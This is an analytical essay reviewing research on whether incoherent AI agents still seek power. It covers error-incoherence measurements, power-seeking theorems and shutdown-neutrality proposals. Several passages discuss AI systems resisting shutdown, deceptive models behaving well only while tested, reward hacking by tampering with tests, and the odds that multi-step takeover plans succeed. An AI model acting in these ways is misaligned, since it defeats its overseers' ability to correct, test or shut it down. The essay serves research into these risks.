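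The participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 forum post, one reader pointed out that entities with simple goals score better on the first two versions of the question, while the third is about internal conflict. A thermostat does well on the first two and Google does badly, because Google has many aims that are hard to summarise, though those aims could still be compatible. Someone who keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it is incoherent in the third sense, however simple their goals.

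The distinction matters for instrumental convergence because an agent with a complicated set of compatible goals has as much use for resources as an agent with one simple goal, but an agent whose parts work against each other may waste whatever it acquires. The survey can't distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

Sohl-Dickstein suggested another reason for caution. People may judge an agent incoherent because they don't understand its plans. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

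Greater intelligence could also make up for lower coherence. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 80% to 30%, effective capability still rises from 8 to 30. Another reader of the forum post made a similar point by imagining a civilisation of orcas, which would be much safer living next to nematodes than next to humans, even if nematodes are more coherent. So even an accurate ranking would not show that smarter systems are less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and it rests on six people's opinions about coherence.

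### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They worked in mid-2025 through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method is to have a model attempt the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how widely its individual answers spread around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

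error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its average answer is right.

They originally called this quantity "incoherence", the term used in the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The objection in the forum post was that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense, whereas by this measure a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion, because it could also refer to how few errors a model makes or to whether the errors within a single transcript fit together, and thought "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team settled on "error-incoherence", and explained that the term does not describe how often a model fails or how consistent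 its successful attempts are.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science. They also answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected, and repaired software in SWE-bench, where the error depends on which automated tests the repaired program passes. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each, so some of the variance comes from changes to the prompt.

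Multiple-choice answers are letters, so they have to be converted into numbers before they can be averaged. One way is to assign a probability of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others, then calculate the Brier score.

The following calculation is not in their paper, but it shows how the measure behaves. Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one with probability p. A wrong answer is off by 1 on both options, so its Brier penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. The model's average answer gives p to the right option and 1 − p to the wrong one. Then

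error = 2(1 − p)
bias² = 2(1 − p)²
variance = 2p(1 − p)
error-incoherence = 2p(1 − p) / 2(1 − p) = p

So the model's error-incoherence on this question is simply its chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

When a model's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, it becomes more consistent in the ordinary sense, since two of its runs disagree 18% of the time instead of 50%. But its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because bias falls faster than variance.

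With more than two options, the variance of outright answers is still the chance that two runs disagree, and the error is still twice the chance of a wrong answer. The measure is therefore

error-incoherence = chance that two runs disagree / (2 × chance of a wrong answer)

A model can get a higher score by disagreeing with itself more or by making fewer mistakes. When two models differ in accuracy, a difference in their scores therefore does not show which is less consistent. The score describes only what a model's errors look like when it makes them, which Hägele and colleagues say is what they wanted to measure.

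### Longer reasoning

Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the amount of reasoning a model does or the number of actions it takes. This was true of every model and type of task they tested.

The calculation above doesn't explain this finding. Models were less accurate on the questions that took them longer, and on a single two-option question, lower accuracy means lower error-incoherence.

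Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but that doesn't automatically mean a larger share of their error comes from variance. A hard question may have a tempting wrong answer that the model picks every time. So the higher error rate alone doesn't explain the result, though one reader of the forum post thought it made the result trivially obvious.

Difficulty could also affect the result if the answer key contains mistakes, which Hägele and colleagues assume it does not. Suppose a model answers 100 easy two-option questions, and the key is wrong for three of them. The model always gives the true answer to those three, so it is scored as consistently wrong on them. If it is right 99% of the time on each of the other 97, its error-incoherence over all 100 is only 0.24, compared with about 0.99 under a correct key. On 100 hard questions where the model is right 60% of the time, the same three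 mistakes in the key would lower the score only from 0.60 to about 0.56. The hard questions would then seem to produce more variable errors than the easy ones, but only because of the key. Mistakes in the key could not explain the results on tasks without one, and it's unclear how much they contribute to the other results.

Hägele and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty as an explanation by comparing attempts at the same question. They split a model's attempts into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts.

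For outright answers, this would mean that the wrong answers were spread over more options. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question with four options. Its error-incoherence is 0.4 if it always picks the same wrong option when it errs, and 0.6 if it divides its wrong answers evenly among the three wrong options.

A critic of the study suggested that this comes mostly from how the questions are written, not from the model. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a longer argument could be built for almost any of them. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers. The correlation would still help predict when a model's errors will vary, but it would not show that extra reasoning causes the variation.

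Another result suggests that length is not the cause. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets through their settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget lets a model catch more of its own mistakes. An unusually long attempt at a question may instead be a sign that the model is struggling.

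### Larger models

The evidence about model size is mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter version spent on them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easier groups but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

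The original abstract stressed that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". The forum post called this selective, because in most comparisons error-incoherence fell or stayed about the same as models grew. For example, with Gemma 3 it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. One of the researchers replied that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence was positive in two of their three kinds of evidence. However, one of those two was the survey. Their revised summary calls the relationship "inconsistent", which seems fair.

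Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the data and argued that the rise on hard questions could come entirely from how the score works. The main results use a version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is even more sensitive to accuracy than the Brier version. It calculates the average answer by multiplying probabilities rather than adding them. An option the model didn't choose in a given run has a probability of zero, which would make the product zero, so the method replaces zeros with about one in a trillion. These tiny numbers dominate the result. If a model answers A five times and B four times, its average answer is about 96% A.

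If A is correct, the method therefore gives almost no bias and counts nearly all of the error as variance. Graham and colleagues invented four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the study's code. The last column of the table gives the Brier version, calculated with the formula above.

| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Kullback–Leibler version | Brier version |
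|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible error-incoherence, above a model that answers at random.

The problem remains when we combine many questions. Suppose a weak model always gets five of ten two-option questions wrong and guesses on the other five. Under the Brier version, its total error is 15 and its total variance is 2.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.17. A stronger model always gets one question wrong and is right 90% of the time on the other nine. Its total error is 3.8 and its total variance is 1.62, so its error-incoherence is 0.43. The stronger model changes its answers less often, but it looks much more incoherent because there are far fewer questions it always gets wrong.

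Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the same answers: how evenly a model's answers are spread over the options, how often two of its answers disagree, how often it departs from its most common answer, and how often it fails a question it usually gets right. On GPQA and on the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families.

These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Larger models' answers vary less across repeated runs, but on some hard questions this variation accounts for a larger share of the remaining error. The first result is more relevant to whether AI systems are becoming more predictable, and the second to whether a particular failure is likely to recur in the same way. Reporting error, bias and variance separately would help answer both questions.

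A study of programming agents also found less variation in a stronger model. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) measured how much agents could speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Across several versions of the agent's set-up, the standard deviation of the results was 5–7% of the mean for GPT-5.2 and 13–15% for the weaker GPT-5-mini. Most of these runs used slightly different set-ups, so the figures reflect those differences as well as chance. When the researchers repeated one configuration unchanged, its speedup fell from a factor of 1.56 to 1.22.

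### An artificial optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also designed a task with an exactly known goal: finding the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function in four dimensions. They recorded the steps of a standard algorithm as it moved towards that point from 20,000 random starting positions, then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the algorithm's next step. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each network then made 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 new starting positions.

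Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same is true of advanced AI, an imperfect system will more often pursue roughly the right goal badly than the wrong goal well.

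The forum post replied that the smaller networks had high bias because they lacked ability. They lost the correct path and stopped making progress, rather than competently heading somewhere else. A reader defended the experiment as at least some evidence about whether models learn the right target or general competence first, and complained that the post had not addressed this.

In this experiment, unlike the others, the variance measures differences between starting positions rather than between repeated attempts. The networks always chose the most probable next symbol, so a network that started twice from the same position would take the same path. A network could therefore have high variance and still be completely predictable.

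### Averaging repeated attempts

If errors come mostly from variance, combining several attempts should remove them. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance are both 0.5 for single answers, averaging groups of four cuts variance to 0.125, which lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging groups of 32 lowers it to about 0.03.

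Combining attempts makes a model more consistent but not necessarily better. If an operator runs a model nine times on a question with two options and takes the majority answer, a model that is right 60% of the time will have a correct majority 73% of the time, but one that is right 40% of the time will have a correct majority only 27% of the time. Similarly, if a model slightly favours an action its developers don't want, taking the majority makes that action more likely.

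Averaging is also easier for questions than for actions, because an agent that has deleted a database can't go back and try eight more times. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it, though they think other forms of error correction could work where averaging can't.

### Whether test errors bear on goals

One reader of the forum post argued that high variance is reassuring: if a capable system's failures are mostly variance, that is some evidence that it does not have a stable wrong goal. The reader reasoned that a competent agent with a wrong goal knows which action best serves that goal and will usually take it every time, so its failures should show up as bias. For example, an AI system in a video game learned to run consistently to the right when its developers wanted it to collect a coin. An agent that picked a new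 goal at random each day would keep undoing its own work, which doesn't fit well with the assumption that it is highly competent. The reader did not claim to know how strong this evidence is.

Evidence from science questions is probably weak. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually doesn't know the answer, and whether it guesses the same way each time reveals little about what it would do with more power. The forum post separates bias caused by lack of ability from bias caused by "propensity", a tendency to act in unwanted ways. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, so they can't confidently apply it to open-ended or hidden goals.

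The safety questions are more relevant here. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it isn't typical. But someone who asked only once could easily have reported a firm attitude to disconnection that the model doesn't have.

The forum post's author also asks why high variance should be reassuring if bias is tiny. A model with a bias² of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, but it hardly ever fails, and the score doesn't rule out goals that conflict with ours. One of the researchers replied that this would still be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal the model pursued would differ between copies and change over time. In a separate exchange with a reader who had defended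 the study, the author argued that a deceptive system would look "incoherent" but friendly while being measured. If it behaves well whenever it is tested, its only errors on the tests will be ordinary slips.

The researcher's reply is convincing only if the tests resemble the situations in which a hidden goal would matter. The researcher also pointed out that a deceptive system has a large bias in those situations, but researchers would have to observe the system there to detect that bias.

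Training can also give a model the wrong goal directly. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and the training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. More capable models have less variance and a smaller first gap, but the second gap does not shrink. For example, a model that becomes very good at earning reward for passing software tests, including by tampering with them, has little variance, but its bias will not shrink as it improves. The second gap was close to zero in the study because the tasks had suitable objectives. In practice it may become the main source of error, so Hägele and colleagues want more research on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

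Their theoretical reason to expect variance is that a language model is not naturally an optimiser. It moves through a vast space of possible internal states as it writes, and very few systems of that kind pursue a fixed objective. The forum post objects that very few such systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Developers are also working hard to build agents that can stay on a difficult task for a long time. The researcher agreed that any useful property takes effort to train, but replied that developers try to reduce errors in general and pay little attention to whether the remaining ones come from bias or variance.

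This is true of developers' direct aims, but long tasks may indirectly push developers to reduce variance. A small chance of a random mistake at every step threatens any long project, whereas a developer can sometimes fix a consistent mistake after finding it. We don't know whether this pressure will reduce random or consistent errors faster.

After the criticism, the team softened its blog post. It had described the results as "evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, and now describes them as "a piece of evidence". The team also replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with a new paragraph on the limits of the method. The warning was correct, because a system that mismanages a power station for no particular reason can still cause a disaster.

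### Repeating the same contradiction

Error-incoherence doesn't measure coherence in the decision-theoretic sense. A model that always gives both an event and its negation a probability of 0.6 has no variance, but a trader can make a Dutch book against it. GPT-OSS-120B came close to this when its stock forecasts contradicted each other, even though nearly all of them stayed the same across five runs. Similarly, a model that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is perfectly repeatable. Its error-incoherence isn't even defined, because questions about preferences have no right answer.

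A coherent agent can also vary its behaviour. The best strategy in rock, paper, scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, and a measure based on variance would count this as noise. Graham and colleagues add that a question may be ambiguous, so that a model interprets it differently in different runs, or the model may be indifferent between the answers. They cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2025), who added a neutral option to questions that asked models to choose between the lives of people from different countries. GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time. Some of the variation in its forced choices, including those Mazeika and colleagues used to calculate exchange rates, may therefore come from indifference.

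To exclude these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had high stakes or an obviously good answer. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model group the replies so that those in different groups contradicted each other. Across 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average spread was equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 replies took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Developers train models to answer many questions like these in a particular way, so the models may be less consistent on other questions.

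Models that researchers fine-tuned on narrow data to study misalignment were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. The training also lowered its score on a mathematics test from 94% to 78%, so general damage may explain part of the inconsistency. But several other fine-tuned models were inconsistent without losing any mathematical ability. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for an AI system with bad goals. A model that describes itself differently from one run to the next may be a poor guide to how a system with stable bad goals would behave.

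An agent can also be consistent by repeating the same error. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by agents based on four models. Agents that followed at most two different sequences of actions on a task were right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41–65% for those that followed four or more. On the hardest tasks, the relationship reversed for three of the four models, and consistent agents were wrong in 52 of 61 cases. This is partly because the paper defines hard tasks as those the models mostly fail. Still, it classifies about 70% of these failures as an agent confidently repeating a wrong answer. An operator who trusted an agent for its consistency would not have noticed them.

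## Whether power-seeking theorems survive when agents are only partly coherent

Language models contradict themselves, but most do so much less often than a random chooser would. The last two steps of the argument are that survival, resources and power raise expected utility for most utility functions (step 4), and that advanced agents will therefore tend to pursue them (step 5). The best-known theorem behind step 4 covers only agents that choose perfectly. A later theorem covers many ways of choosing badly, but not all.

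### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in a Markov decision process. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes total reward, with later rewards discounted.

Their small maze has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a room on the left or right, or move to a terminal state that represents shutdown. It can never leave the room or terminal state it chooses. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either of two states or alternate between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one of the two states and can visit the other at most every second step.

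If an arrangement of rewards makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes going right strictly better, because the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. Every arrangement that favours left therefore has a distinct partner that favours right. Some arrangements that favour right have no partner, because only the right-hand room lets the agent settle in a second state. Turner and colleagues express this by saying that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions. "Most" refers to a count of arrangements, which need not be equally likely in practice.

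The clearest result about shutdown concerns an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Suppose one of the eight states gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The agent can't stay at the start or in the entrance to either room, so if the reward is in one of those three states, its choices make no difference. In the other five cases, the agent does best by going left in two, going right in two and shutting down in one. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. An agent that shuts down can't reach any other state, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

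They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from it, taken over many possible reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable discounted reward − reward of the current state)

γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Each of the two states on the right where the agent can settle has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The state on the left where it can settle has a power of about 0.58 if the agent is patient.

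Optimal policies don't seek power in every environment. The result about long-run reward concerns where an agent ends up, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power along the way is a detour for most reward functions. They also note that real agents are rarely optimal and usually can't observe the whole state of the world, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

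### Agents that choose badly

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It considers a decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n such rearrangements never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

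Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximises utility survives in four of the six possible orders. An agent that minimises utility also survives in four, because the ghost is the worst outcome in only two. A third agent accepts anything worth at least 3 and picks at random among the acceptable outcomes. It is certain to survive in two of the six orders and has an even chance in the other four.

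Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for several ways of choosing:

- maximising expected utility, including with ties broken at random;
- minimising expected utility;
- choosing by a softmax rule, which makes an option exponentially more likely as its expected utility rises;
- drawing a few options at random and taking the best;
- satisficing, which means picking at random among the options that are good enough;
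- quantilizing, which means picking at random from, say, the best tenth of the options.

The same holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. An agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random also survives two-thirds of the time.

Even an agent with no preferences tends to survive, because all these agents choose a final outcome and then reach it without fail. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. If two of three outcomes require survival, every rule on the list survives two-thirds of the time on average over the six orders, because the rule treats the outcomes alike. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that is confused about what it wants but good at getting it, and not to one that knows what it wants but keeps making mistakes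 on the way.

The theorem doesn't cover several kinds of agent. An agent that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing its utility function doesn't change what it does. An agent that learns too poorly isn't retargetable either. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward placed outside that room could affect its behaviour. The general result also doesn't cover decision rules that depend on something other than expected utility, such as the order of the options, although some of them may still be retargetable.

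An agent can also be retargetable over actions but not over outcomes, which may make it less likely to survive. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions. If four are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe, an agent that picks an action at random will die four times out of five. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will also die under four-fifths of the ways of assigning five different rewards to the five actions. But an agent that plans ahead would take the ladder under most ways of assigning rewards to later states of the game.

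Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are usually more retargetable, because developers want methods that can direct a system to many different tasks. If so, the retargetability that makes a system useful also helps it meet the theorem's conditions. They present this as speculation, and also speculate that different rewards would give a trained system different internal goals.

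### Noisy choices and long plans

Neither paper works through the following example, which puts the noise in the agent's actions. One of three outcomes is worth 1 to the agent, and the other two are worth 0. Shutdown leads to the first outcome, and staying on lets the agent bring about either the second or the third. The agent chooses between shutdown and staying on by a softmax rule, the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. The rule's sharpness, β, is 1 divided by the temperature.

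Staying on is worth 1 if the agent values the second or third outcome, and shutdown is worth 1 if it values the first. In each case the agent takes the better action with probability s = 1/(1 + exp(−β)). If it is equally likely to value each outcome, its average chance of staying on is

(s + s + (1 − s)) / 3 = (1 + s) / 3

The last column of the table gives the result when staying on opens up 99 outcomes instead of two.

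| Sharpness | Takes the better action | Stays on (two outcomes) | Stays on (99 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The tendency to stay on grows smoothly with coherence, and there is no threshold at which it appears. An agent that makes the wrong choice more than a quarter of the time shows nearly half the full effect, and one that errs 5% of the time shows about 90% of it. When staying on makes many outcomes possible, the agent's reliability becomes the main limit on how often it stays on.

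The table assumes that an agent that stays on will then get the outcome it values. If the agent is equally noisy in its next choice and knows this, staying on is worth less to it because it may use its options badly. At a sharpness of 1, the value of staying on is only 0.73, and the agent's average chance of staying on falls from 0.58 to 0.54.

Random mistakes are more likely to ruin long plans than short ones. Suppose each step of a plan to acquire power independently succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the plan. A 100-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, while a ten-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time. Random mistakes are therefore much better protection against an elaborate takeover than against a simple act of resistance such as preventing a shutdown, which may take only a step or two.

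Error correction also removes much of this protection. If the agent notices nine out of ten failed steps and can retry each of those once, its success rate per step rises from 99% to about 99.89%, and it completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time. Even without correction, the plan's 37% chance of success is good enough if success is worth more than 2.7 times as much as the safe alternative and the agent loses only that alternative by failing.

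Step 4 holds under this kind of noise, because the agent still has a utility function and benefits from having more options. The noise weakens step 5 by making the agent less likely to do what would benefit it, and less likely to succeed if it tries.

### Cycles, contradictory beliefs and changing goals

Cyclic preferences can reverse the tendency to keep options open. Let X be the outcome of shutdown and let Y and Z be the outcomes available to an agent that stays on. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If it looks ahead, it expects to choose Y over Z after staying on, and it prefers X to Y, so it shuts down. If all three preferences are reversed, it expects to choose Z over Y, but it prefers X to Z, so it shuts down again.

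These are the only two ways to have a cycle among three outcomes. In both, an agent with foresight therefore takes the action that leaves it fewer options. An agent without foresight may stay on in both, because either Y or Z looks better to it than X, but it will then end up with the other one. Step 4 fails here because the agent has no utility function that power could help it maximize.

The result depends on shutdown being part of the cycle. An agent that has cyclic preferences among three projects but prefers all of them to being turned off has the usual reason to stay on, though it may waste resources switching between them. The argument from exploitation is also strongest against cycles, so they are the kind of incoherence that developers and competition are most likely to remove.

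Contradictory beliefs weaken the argument less. An agent might think it has an 80% chance of achieving its goal if it stays on and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Suppose its other credences imply different figures, and either number could shift by ten percentage points depending on how the question comes up. Staying on will still look much better. The agent isn't an expected utility maximiser, so step 3 fails, but step 5 still holds because it only requires the agent to rank the two actions correctly.

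Contradictory beliefs make it harder to predict whether an agent will make a risky attempt to gain power than whether it will protect itself when doing so is easy and takes few resources. A risky plan might be worth trying if it has a 3% chance of success but not if it has a 1% chance. If the agent's beliefs imply both figures, whether it tries the plan depends on which one it acts on.

An agent's goals may also change with the context. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change and that their ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Suppose we drop the first assumption in the three-outcome example. The agent values Y now, but by the time it chooses between Y and Z, it is equally likely to value X, Y or Z, and it picks at random if it values X. It then has a 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 chance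 of getting Y. Staying on is worth half as much to the agent as before, so it will give up or risk less to stay on, but it still prefers staying on to a shutdown that is certain to give it nothing.

A system with many shifting goals can still have convergent instrumental goals. Instrumental convergence is about what different goals have in common, so a model that plays a different role in each conversation might protect itself in most of them. But such a system lacks a reason to expect that resources it gathers in one role will serve that role later. This weakens step 5 most for projects that last longer than any one of the system's goals.

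An agent that foresees such changes might try to prevent them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires has some bias towards preserving them. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Missing preferences as a way to keep agents shutdownable

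Gaps in an agent's preferences also block step 3, and they make step 4 less likely to apply. An agent might act like a committee of two members, each of whom values one of the three outcomes at random. The agent has a preference only when both members agree. The probability that both favour staying on is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the probability that both favour shutdown is 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases, the members disagree, so the agent has no preference about being shut down.

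Thornley, whose criticism of coherence theorems relies on the same kind of gap, proposes to create one deliberately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem that motivates this proposal. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on the menu of options, that it reasons backwards from its later choices, and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Thornley also makes two assumptions about how the agent compares lotteries. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

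An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore have neither preference. Exact indifference would end if either option improved slightly, but a gap like the one between the egg and the album would remain. Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer a productive hour to an idle one, but has no preference between an hour and a day, however productive the day.

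Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026) that trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. Cullen and colleagues scored them on two measures:

- Neutrality is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent brings about a given length of game. It is highest when every length is equally likely.
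- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it brings about.

The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both. But Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness ignores the benefits of a longer game. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent makes the game longer and collects 100, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 50.5 on average. Both get a perfect score for usefulness. The loss can be made as large as we like by increasing the reward in the long game. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

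The loss is hard to avoid because the behaviour that causes it is also the evidence that the agent has a gap in its preferences. An agent that was merely indifferent about length would choose the long game as soon as it offered one more coin. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous situations. Thorstad thinks the case that they are likely to do so is weak.

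One of Thorstad's reasons is that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it has found in the street but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an AI system's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on might cause harm, which matters to any agent that wants to avoid that harm. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to whether it interferes with the shutdown button. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to be averse to such interference, or to always do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

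Even if neutrality had no drawbacks, further training might close the gaps in the agent's preferences, which it seems to have no reason to protect. The proposal also removes only one convergent goal, survival, and step 4 still applies to the rest. For any given length of time, a neutral agent still prefers to achieve as much as possible, so it may have as much use for money, computing power or influence as any other agent.

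### Objections that apply to ideal agents too

Perfect coherence doesn't guarantee power-seeking either. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about how it achieves an outcome. In a single choice between two options, this agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if only one would give it more power.

With three or more options, some become likelier than others. Gallow shows that if the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is biased towards options that leave less to chance. The spread of values that an option's expected utility might take is proportional to

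√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities that the option gives to the possible outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. Averaging over several outcomes pulls expected utility towards the middle, so a certain outcome is more likely to come out best and also more likely to come out worst. The resulting bias can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

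The bias toward choices that leave less to chance has no simple connection with survival or resources. Gallow suggests that if an agent is new and disruptive, keeping it running may leave more to chance than shutting it down. An agent that can't predict its own later choices would also leave more to chance by keeping itself running, so noise in its choices may slightly strengthen the bias against survival.

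When choices come in sequence, Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. The three-outcome example shows why. The agent has three plans: shut down, stay on and choose Y, or stay on and choose Z. Given any two of these plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, but two of the three begin with staying on. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow acknowledged that this bias can conflict with the one against leaving things to chance, and that it is hard to say which will be stronger. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

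Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power by default. By his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other, plus at least one more. Survival usually meets this condition, because a living agent can do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. Tarsney proves that an expected utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, nearly every such agent will choose it.

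Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its abilities in every respect. Tarsney thinks the more serious limitation is that real options usually involve trade-offs, and no measure of power can rank all of these options in a way that predicts what agents will choose.

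His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

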